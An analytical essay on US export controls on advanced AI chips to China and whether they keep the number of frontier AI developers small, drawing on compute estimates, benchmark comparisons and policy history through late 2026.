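# Chip export controls and the number of developers at the AI frontier

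## The chips, the controls and the argument

In October 2022 the United States began using export controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Under these rules, a supplier needs a government licence to provide certain goods, and lately certain services, to listed countries and their companies. The US government has mostly defended the controls on military grounds. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI itself support them for a different reason, related to how many developers can build the most capable models, known as the "frontier".

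The argument is roughly that frontier models take enormous numbers of advanced chips, so if Chinese companies can't get the chips, only a few firms, all in the United States, will be at the frontier. One government can regulate those firms, a handful of firms can strike a deal with each other, and they may be far enough ahead of everyone else to slow down when a model looks dangerous. The main reply is that the remaining firms will race each other at least as hard as before.

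### Why frontier training takes so many chips

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds it text, compares its predictions with what came next, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took around 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The H100, a chip that the US company Nvidia released in 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in this kind of work. One chip would therefore need about 1,600 years to train GPT-4, and 10,000 chips would need about two months. The chips also have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so developers put them in large data centres with very fast links between them, and 10,000 chips scattered among small owners are a poor substitute.

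Developers keep adding compute (processing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres) because of the scaling laws, the observed pattern that more training compute gives smoothly better results. Dario Amodei illustrated this pattern in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, using invented but indicative numbers. A $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading US developers, so he has both a close view of the subject and a commercial stake in it.

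Training also gets cheaper. If a better method doubles what each dollar buys, the 40% model costs $5 million instead of $10 million, and Amodei guessed that such gains multiply what a dollar buys by about four each year. He thinks companies put the whole saving into a more capable model rather than buy fewer chips, because the more capable model is worth so much. If he is right, this year's frontier stays expensive even as last year's gets cheaper to reach, and a chip shortage hurts developers at the frontier most. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

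Very few companies can supply those chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and its main rivals in design (AMD, Google, Amazon) are American too. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best ones. TSMC's most advanced production depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build, and on other tools and chemicals from Japanese and US suppliers such as Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials. The fast memory beside the processor comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. A newcomer would have to replace several of these firms at once, and each relies on know-how built up over decades.

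Under "foreign direct product" rules, US export law can cover an item made abroad if its maker used US technology or software to produce it, as almost all makers of advanced chips do. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, added more rules of this type for chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). China has its own chips, above all Huawei's Ascend series, which Amodei judged substantially less capable than Nvidia's and hard to produce in quantity.

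### The controls from 2022 to the end of 2026

BIS issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It followed with further rules on 17 October 2023, which took effect a month later. BIS said the controls aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". The 2022 rule still allowed sales of weaker chips, and Nvidia sold China one of these, the H800. The 2023 rules closed that gap and extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this extension still applies. "D:5" is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.

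US policy then reversed twice in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into tiers with different access to chips. In May, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Nvidia had also designed another reduced-performance chip for China, the H20. In April the government required Nvidia to have a licence to sell the H20 there, which stopped the trade, but in July it promised to grant the licences.

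On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a far stronger chip. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) set out the terms in January. Officials would judge each application on its merits, provided that the sale did not reduce the production capacity available to US customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product. According to the law firm Pillsbury, shipments of a given product to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what the maker ships for use in the United States.

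Instead of buying chips, a Chinese company could rent time on them in somebody else's data centre. The 2023 rule forbade exports to third countries "for" a Chinese company but left unclear whether this covered rental, and BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. In January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said on the podcast ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of several US cloud companies. He said Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that a good part of it was for Chinese firms.

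BIS moved against this practice with a rule that it released on 16 November 2026 and that took effect on publication three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the terms:

- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". Linked data centres count together, and so does access through a middleman.
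- The rule reaches chips already in place. If a data centre that bought them for other customers starts to serve a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs authorisation.
- Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the end user is a US-headquartered company and the monthly reports are in order.
- Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or viewer sees next, is exempt once the parties file for the exemption.
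- The AI Diffusion Rule, which nobody had enforced, is formally gone.

Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips ("SI" is for "super intelligence", the US government's current name for AI). Frontier developers use far more than either number. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation by early 2025.

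Data centres that already served Chinese customers on this scale got 90 days to obtain a licence. VOA reports that BIS, in guidance of 1 December, gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 and said it would consider requests case by case. How much rental stops therefore depends on decisions BIS has yet to make. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and Moonshot, may already have to delay their next models.

The rule's legal basis is weaker than its text suggests. BIS now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open sarcasm. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points to the earlier guidance and notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the power. The House passed that bill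 in January 2026. This history would help a data centre operator that took BIS to court.

### The argument in six premises

The case for compute denial (using export controls to keep a country's developers short of compute) as a way to make the frontier safer depends on six claims:

1. The controls substantially cut the compute that developers outside the United States, which in practice means in China, can use.
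2. Without that compute, those developers cannot reach the frontier.
3. The frontier therefore sits in a few firms under one government.
4. That government can bind all of them to a common rule, meaning a limit on speed that applies to every frontier developer at once.
5. Because the firms are few, they can also coordinate with each other.
6. Their lead over everyone else gives them time to slow down without losing it.

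Premises 1 to 3 form a chain, and if any of them is false, the rest of the argument has little support. Only one of premises 4 and 5 has to hold, since a slowdown could come either from a government that can and will impose a limit or from firms that can keep to a voluntary agreement. Premise 6 matters in both cases, because a slowdown would defeat its purpose if it let a Chinese developer take the lead after three months.

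Premise 3 contains two separate claims, that the frontier developers all answer to the same government and that there are few of them. Chip controls affect the first by keeping Chinese companies from the frontier. They don't reduce the number of American developers, which depends on who can raise the money and hire the researchers.

The objection that the survivors race harder is compatible with premises 1 to 3. It mainly challenges premise 5, because five firms that each fear losing their place to the other four may be no more able to slow down than ten. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this situation in the industry, where leaders increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary but no single company can risk slowing down alone. The objection also weakens premise 6, since a one-year lead over China is of little use to a firm whose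 nearest rival is a domestic one a few weeks behind. Premise 4 still holds in principle, because a government can restrain racing firms if it is willing to.

It matters whether the critic says the firms will race "as hard as before" or "harder". If they race as hard as before, the controls don't help by this route, though there might still be other reasons to want them. If they race harder, for instance because chips that would have gone to China go to US rivals instead, the controls could make the danger worse.

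### Who has made the argument

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher on AI policy, combined several parts of this argument in 2023. He called a world more "multipolar" when more developers are near the frontier and the gaps between them are smaller, and he treated multipolarity as a drawback when judging any plan to slow AI. A measure that holds back only the leaders lets the others catch up. He noted that export controls slow China in particular, and thought that two Western developers would find it easier to coordinate than a Western and a Chinese one. These points cover much of premises 3 and 5. But he meant them to hold only other things being equal, and he said he was unsure how slowing AI would affect coordination.

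Amodei's essay is the best-known defence of the controls by the head of a frontier developer, but it supports only part of the argument. He asserts premises 1 and 2, that well-enforced controls are "the only thing" that can keep China from getting millions of chips, and that without millions of chips it will not have the most powerful models. He hopes for a "unipolar" world, with the United States and its allies as the single pole. He expects several US companies to have the chips whatever happens to China, so he is not predicting a small number of firms. He also doesn't argue that these firms would be easier to regulate or would coordinate. His stated goal is to stop China from gaining military dominance. He suggests that a temporary lead could be made to last if AI systems help build still smarter ones, which is a reason to use the lead for speed rather than for safety work.

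Other writers come closer to the full argument. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* defends the controls as a limit on proliferation, arguing by analogy with nuclear weapons that existential risk is lower when fewer actors have powerful AI. It concedes that people who accept this will still disagree about which actors those should be, and that Chinese researchers have no reason to take the American answer for granted. It also raises the possibility of a policy under which China could buy no chips but could rent plenty, with monitoring for dangerous uses. The November 2026 rule does nearly the opposite. On premise 4, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about both domestic regulation and international restraint, but less so about domestic regulation. *America First* suggests that US developers could pace themselves together and still keep their lead, because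 slowing the US frontier would probably slow open models elsewhere too. The essay labels this speculation.

### The same controls for the sake of winning

Many supporters of the controls want the United States to win the AI race, and want none of this. When the November rule came out, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, praised it for protecting American leadership in the race for superintelligence, VOA reported. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Two months before the rule, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the Treasury on a slowdown: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

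People who want the United States to win want to extend its lead over China, while people who hold the concentration argument want to use the time that lead gives for testing and for fixing the problems that tests find. Both can support the same chip rule and then disagree over the first law that would slow an American company.

They can also disagree about the chips. The administration defended the H200 sales of January 2026 as good for the "American technology ecosystem", and someone who wants US commercial dominance can coherently favour selling China chips in one month and cutting off its chip rentals in another. The H200 sales were a mistake according to the concentration argument, because they gave more compute to developers whom no US regulator can reach.

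Some people who want to slow AI development also oppose a concentrated frontier. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a 2025 scenario of AI catastrophe, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. Part of its plan is to spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

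## What counts as an actor at the frontier, and how many there are

Premise 3 counts firms and governments, and people who make the argument also tend to count everyone who has any access to a frontier-level model. One of these three numbers can rise while another falls, and a chip rule that lowers one may not change the others.

### Builders, governments and users

A firm is a builder if it could train a frontier model, but outsiders can only see which firms have done so. Having chips isn't enough. Nvidia designs the world's best chips, yet its own best model was about 17 months behind the frontier on 1 September 2026, based on scores from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A firm like that could still catch up, so any list of builders may go out of date.

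A government counts as an actor if it can order a developer to stop work. For most developers, that is the government of the country where they have their headquarters and staff. Other governments may have partial control. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, for example, Malaysia can close the data centre and the United States can refuse a licence for the chips, but neither can order the company to stop work.

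"Users" here means people who can run or retrain a model for their own purposes without asking its developer. A closed model has almost none, because customers reach it through servers that the developer or its partners control. Anyone with suitable hardware can be a user of an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters. On 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* ("Comparison of open-weight models") listed 18 hosting offers for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 29 for GLM-5.3, both Chinese models. Some of these offers came from US companies such as Databricks and SambaNova.

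In June 2026, the number of people who could run a strong Chinese model without anyone's permission jumped, while the number of firms able to build such models hardly changed. Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, had just published the weights of GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks on its own. At the time, the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release two stronger models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits, and added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

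Chip controls affect developers' ability to build frontier models. If they had pushed Zhipu away from the frontier the day after it published the weights of GLM-5.2, there would have been one fewer builder, but the number of users would have kept rising. Zhipu later delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Until it published them, Zhipu could still choose who had the model.

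The number of firms can also rise while the number of governments with authority over them falls. If two Chinese developers dropped out and three American start-ups caught up, there would be one more developer than before, but one government would have authority over all of them. Start-ups could plausibly catch up. In July 2026, Thinking Machines, a young US company, released models that were less than a year behind the frontier on Epoch AI's scale.

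### Counting developers by how far behind they are

One sensible cutoff for how far behind a developer can be and still count is the length of the intended slowdown. If the leaders pause for six months, any developer less than six months behind could pass them in that time, assuming it keeps up its own speed. Someone who wants a six-month pause should therefore count all of these developers, though a three-month pause would allow a shorter list.

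A developer's lag is the number of months it will need to match the leader's present capability. Nobody can observe that in advance, so the usual estimate is how long ago the best model in the world was as good as the developer's best model is now. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table gives these backward-looking estimates, based on Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. Each row includes the developers in the rows above it.

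| Maximum lag | Best score in the world at that time | Developers whose best model now reaches it | Number | Home governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | Anthropic | 1 | United States |
| 3 months | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | adds OpenAI | 2 | United States |
| 6 months | 156.2 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | adds Moonshot, Google DeepMind, Alibaba | 5 | United States, China |
| 12 months | 150.0 (GPT-5) | adds xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Zhipu, Thinking Machines | 10 | United States, China |

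The number of developers at the frontier depends on the date used to define it. Five developers are at or above the frontier as it stood on 1 March 2026, but only two are at or above the frontier as it stood on 5 March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro with a score of 158.6. Using 1 February instead adds xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, for a total of eight.

The scores are also uncertain. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, missed the six-month list by less than 0.1 point, while Epoch AI's 90% range for xAI's best model runs from 154.5 to 158.3. Even Anthropic's place as sole leader is uncertain, since it led OpenAI by 0.8 points and the range for each company's model is about six points wide.

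The list of governments changes less with the cutoff. It contains only the United States until the cutoff reaches just under six months, when China is added. The first European developer, Mistral, enters at around 20 months. So on the September data, premise 3 was true for anyone who needed a lead of up to five months, and false for anyone who needed seven.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), Goldstein and Salib, law and philosophy scholars writing about competition, put OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and maybe xAI at the "bleeding edge". They argue that this short list exaggerates how concentrated the industry is. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team regularly offer models that would have been at the edge six months earlier, and training such a model costs a fraction of what the leader paid. For most customers, a cheap model six months behind the edge is a real alternative.

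People worried about safety may have their own reason to include followers. If a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of skill, say at designing a pathogen, a developer a year behind reaches that level a year later, and its model is just as dangerous even if others are further ahead by then. The longer list is therefore more useful for judging how many people will eventually have a new capability, though the short list is enough for judging who will have it first.

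### How the choice of test changes the count

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes the index that the trade press quotes most. Version 5.0.1, current in November 2026, consists of nine sets of tasks, mostly text and in English, and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. A fifth of the general-knowledge score depends on how rarely a model makes things up.

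Changes to the tests have widened the gap between Anthropic's Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. On a version from the summer, Opus 5 scored 63 and Kimi K3 scored 60, as did GLM-5.3. On a later version, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* lists Opus 5 at 51 and Kimi K3 at 44. GLM-5.3's score was 32 by mid-November. The scores fell even though nobody had made the models worse. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who collects the scores, warns that figures from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

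Artificial Analysis (2026) said in September that it was adding more private tests "to prevent gaming". Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes such gaming and says many companies buy training data that resembles the tests on which they are behind. Interconnects calls this standard across the industry and doesn't single out Chinese developers. The total scores can't show whether the wider gap means that Kimi K3's earlier score was inflated or only that harder tests separate strong models better.

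Results vary even more between individual tests. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, its model Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to the blogger scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Kimi K3 also came first in a contest for building attractive web pages. But on a test of factual knowledge that penalises invented answers, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored three leading Chinese models between −10 and +6 in April, and three leading American models between +20 and +33. A count of frontier developers would therefore include Moonshot if it were based on web design, but no Chinese developer if it were based on factual reliability.

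The ranking had changed again by late November, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place with 65 points, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. So Google had led within the past three months, although it was not on the three-month list in Epoch AI's September data.

### Weighting firms by size

A plain count treats a giant and a start-up as equals. Economists often use the effective number of firms instead, which is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares:

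N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Four firms with a quarter of the market each give 1 / (4 × 0.0625) = 4. If one of the four has 97% and the others have 1% each, the result is about 1.06, because the three small firms barely affect it.

The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the kind of chip used for AI, in 2023. The square of Nvidia's share is 0.81, and the remaining 10% adds at most 0.01, so the effective number of suppliers was about 1.2. The three largest cloud companies together had 74% of their market that year. Assuming the three were equal in size, the effective number was about 4 if one other firm held the rest of the market and about 5.5 if many tiny firms shared it. An uneven split among the three would lower both figures.

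Comparable shares for frontier developers are hard to find, as the OECD says of AI models generally, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose three American developers have 40%, 30% and 20% of the compute used for frontier training, and two Chinese developers have 5% each. The effective number is 1 / 0.295, or about 3.4. If export controls remove the Chinese developers and the Americans take over their compute in proportion, it falls to about 2.8. The plain count drops from five to three, but as measured by the effective number, most of the rivalry was already between the Americans.

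This measure can also mislead. A developer with 5% of the compute and a model as good as the leader's puts as much pressure on the leader as a large developer would, and can break an agreement just as easily. A developer's lag is therefore more informative than its market share for questions about racing. The effective number is more useful for seeing who controls the supplies that everyone needs.

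### More developers during the years of control

The number of developers at what the OECD calls the "AI economic frontier" rose from two to eight over the three years to 2026. US chip controls were in force throughout. The eight include large technology companies and specialised AI firms from the United States and China. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the total number of developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar work rose from 9 to 47.

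The economic frontier, unlike the frontier discussed so far, consists of the models that offer the highest quality at their price. Suppose one company sells a model of quality 60 for $10 and another sells one of quality 30 for 20 cents. Both models are on the economic frontier as long as nobody offers a better one for the same price. A developer can therefore reach this frontier by selling a weaker model at a low price, which takes far fewer chips than building the best model.

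So the OECD's figure doesn't show that eight firms could build the world's most capable model, but it does count against the simple argument that chip controls are enough to keep the field small. The field grew anyway, partly because of American firms that the controls didn't restrict. The figure is little evidence of whether the controls worked on China, since nobody knows how many Chinese developers there would have been without them. The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic and finds that nearly all leading models come from the United States and China.

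### The gap between the United States and China

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index in late November 2026, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between.

The 18-point gap came just after a jump at the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists Anthropic's September model at 50. If both Anthropic scores come from the same version of the index, the leader gained 15 points in under three months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points below the leader's September score. That would put its lag at more than two months, but we can't tell from these scores how much more.

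Estimates in months cover different pairs of models and different periods:

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the US frontier, average since 2023 | 7 months (lowest 4, highest 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models and the frontier, September 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
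| Epoch AI, reported by Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese models, if tighter controls and limits on copying from US models bite | up to 9 months |

The estimates all put the United States ahead, by between about three months and most of a year. They agree less than they seem to, partly because "open-weight" and "Chinese" are no longer nearly the same category. In April 2026, Chinese developers had made all ten of the top open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index. By November, a US model from Thinking Machines ranked fourth among open-weight models, and Alibaba had kept its new Qwen 4 closed. The nine-month figure is also a forecast, so it should carry less weight than the measurements.

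The four-month figure also depends on looking backwards. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that speed a follower would need about seven months to make up eight points. The measurement date matters too. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it was a little over four months behind the first American model to reach its level. By 1 September, with no newer Moonshot model in the data, the lag was almost six months. A developer's lag grows by a month every month until it releases something better, so the average lag is shorter when measured on release days than on ordinary days.

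All of these estimates compare released models. Any developer may have a stronger model that it hasn't released, so the actual gap between developers could be larger or smaller than the published one. The actual gap is the relevant one for a decision to pause training, but outsiders can't measure it.

The Chinese position in November also depended heavily on one company, Moonshot. In Artificial Analysis's table of 17 November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, a point lower than in the later report. The next Chinese open-weight models, from DeepSeek and Zhipu, scored 33 and 32. If Moonshot's next model is late, the measured gap could grow by several months even if nothing changes at the other Chinese developers.

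## Whether the lack of chips keeps foreign developers off the frontier

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by three months to most of a year. Supporters can credit the controls with that gap only if a shortage of chips causes it, and American developers have other advantages, above all money, that could also explain it. The shortage must also still limit Chinese developers despite the workarounds they have found.

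### What a shortage of chips does

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides leading developers' use of compute into research, training and inference (running a finished model for users). A company that can't get enough chips has less compute for all three.

Training starts with pretraining, a long stage in which a model learns from trillions of words. With half the chips, a developer must train a smaller model or wait about twice as long. Post-training comes afterwards and improves particular skills, such as coding.

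A shortage of chips slows research because developers test many ideas on small models before they commit to a big run. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which calls for tighter controls, argues that this harm compounds because a developer with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and finds fewer improvements to its methods. It also argues that the effect grows as AI models do more of the research themselves. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese models, so it would profit from tighter controls.

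Developers make their money from inference. Moonshot paused new subscriptions while it added capacity because it was close to its server limit, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and MiniMax are all unprofitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise funds. A late model can therefore hold up funding and delay the next one.

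### How much compute Chinese developers have

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips Chinese companies get through every route. It measures them in H100-equivalents (a chip's peak speed divided by an H100's), a unit that ignores differences in memory and software.

| Route | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
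| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rental of chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of that capacity, or at least 14 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone had around 5 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled or rented chips.

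The American companies had about five times as much compute as China if China's total includes smuggled and rented chips, and about 14 times as much if it doesn't. The first ratio slightly overstates the American lead, because some of the chips that Chinese companies rent belong to those American companies and so count on both sides.

A rough calculation turns such a ratio into months. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given model by a factor of g each year, and every developer learns them at once. A developer with 1/r of the leader's compute can then match the leader's present model after

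lag in months = 12 × ln(r) / ln(g)

Amodei guessed that g is about four. A developer with half the leader's compute would then trail by six months, one with a fifth by 14, and one with a tenth by 20. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average since 2023. The national totals are a crude guide to any single developer's compute, because each country divides its compute differently among companies and uses. But the comparison suggests that Chinese developers get more out of their chips than the totals imply, or draw on resources from elsewhere.

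### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than ChinaTalk's estimate, and would be about a third of the compute inside China and about as much as xAI had at the time. The estimate draws on indictments, press investigations of chips that disappeared from legal supply chains, and reports about dealers in China. Known allegations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling investigators detect, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%.

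Trade statistics also support this. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Smuggled chips are less useful for training than the same number of chips bought legally. One dealer spoke of orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time, but a large training run needs many thousands in one place. Nvidia also won't service a cluster of smuggled chips.

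Rented chips don't have these drawbacks. If a whole training run happens inside one data centre in Malaysia, the delay in sending data back and forth matters little, although ChinaTalk cited that delay in doubting that Chinese developers could use distant data centres for large runs. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models in Southeast Asia. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Moonshot's Kimi K3. If that is right, Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model of summer 2026, is poor evidence that developers can manage without American chips.

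The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, attributes nearly a quarter of China's compute to remote access and a further fifth to smuggling. ChinaTalk's figures put the two together at just over half. The United States is now trying to close these routes, which supplied roughly half of Chinese developers' compute. The November rule addresses rental. Nvidia has also begun to use technology that tracks the location of its chips, and it reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

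A tighter rule works gradually, because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips. The Institute for Progress found that chips stay in use for frontier training for roughly four years. In December 2025, most of the world's 20 largest known clusters still ran mainly on chips from the H100's generation. Middlemen may also find new places to rent, such as Japan or Kazakhstan, though the November rule covers data centres there too.

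Beijing causes part of the shortage itself. To push buyers towards Chinese chips, it held up imports of the H200 after Washington had allowed them, then let a few companies buy limited numbers. The US ceiling would have allowed about 900,000 H200-equivalents, according to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, or about two years of Chinese production.

### Chips made in China

The research firm TrendForce projects that Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, will take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026 (The Korea Times, *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*, 2026). Foreign suppliers' share would fall to 21%, from 34% in 2025. In the narrower market for high-end AI chips, TrendForce (2026) expected a domestic share of nearly 90%. These figures depend heavily on what analysts count. The bank UBS put the domestic share of AI processors at only 40%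 in 2025.

A high share can simply mean that foreign chips aren't arriving. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* favours the controls, though CFR doesn't sell AI models. The paper estimates 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027, even with generous assumptions about Huawei's factories.

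Memory is the tightest limit for now. The Chinese maker CXMT has only started to produce the generation of fast memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, and about a fifth of what it makes is usable. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's processors, has limited capacity and can't make the most advanced kind. Huawei's processors are also much slower than Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT manages 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with at least 35 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin.

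Chinese chips are further along in inference than in training. A Chinese research executive told Global Times, a state newspaper, that Huawei and Cambricon processors can already handle many inference tasks. A developer can therefore serve customers on domestic chips and save its Nvidia chips for training.

Long training runs are hard because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, and one faulty chip can interrupt all the others. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* noted that Huawei's chips were split among many developers and prone to defects, which made large-scale training much harder but still possible.

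There is little public evidence that Chinese developers can train frontier models on Chinese chips alone. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), which argues for looser controls, said that Zhipu's GLM-5 relied entirely on Chinese chips. But a US rule on foreign chips could now delay Zhipu's next flagship model, so Zhipu apparently still needs foreign chips for its largest training runs. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship on Huawei chips, and Alibaba's chief executive says the next Qwen models are training on Alibaba's own chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

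Critics say the controls created China's chip industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chip production sped up as the controls tightened. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls and still lacks a competitive supply. Both could be right, since the controls can leave Chinese developers short of compute in 2027 and also make it harder for Washington to pressure them in the 2030s, when it may want that leverage more.

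### Getting more from fewer chips

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that a policy built around hardware no longer fits the technology. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute. But DeepSeek still released a strong model at a far lower price than its US competitors. The author credits this to better memory management and AI-generated training data.

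Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that scarcity had forced developers to find ways to use less computing power. One is the "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each word or word fragment, so a very large model takes much less computation to run. DeepSeek also developed a method that reduces the computation a model needs to draw on earlier text.

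Anthropic replies that better methods multiply compute but can't replace it. If a new method makes every chip four times as useful, a developer with 100,000 chips can do what used to take 400,000, but a rival with 500,000 can do what used to take two million, so the ratio between them stays the same. A Chinese developer gains on American developers only while it has methods they lack, and most Chinese developers have published their models' weights, which shows rivals much of the design.

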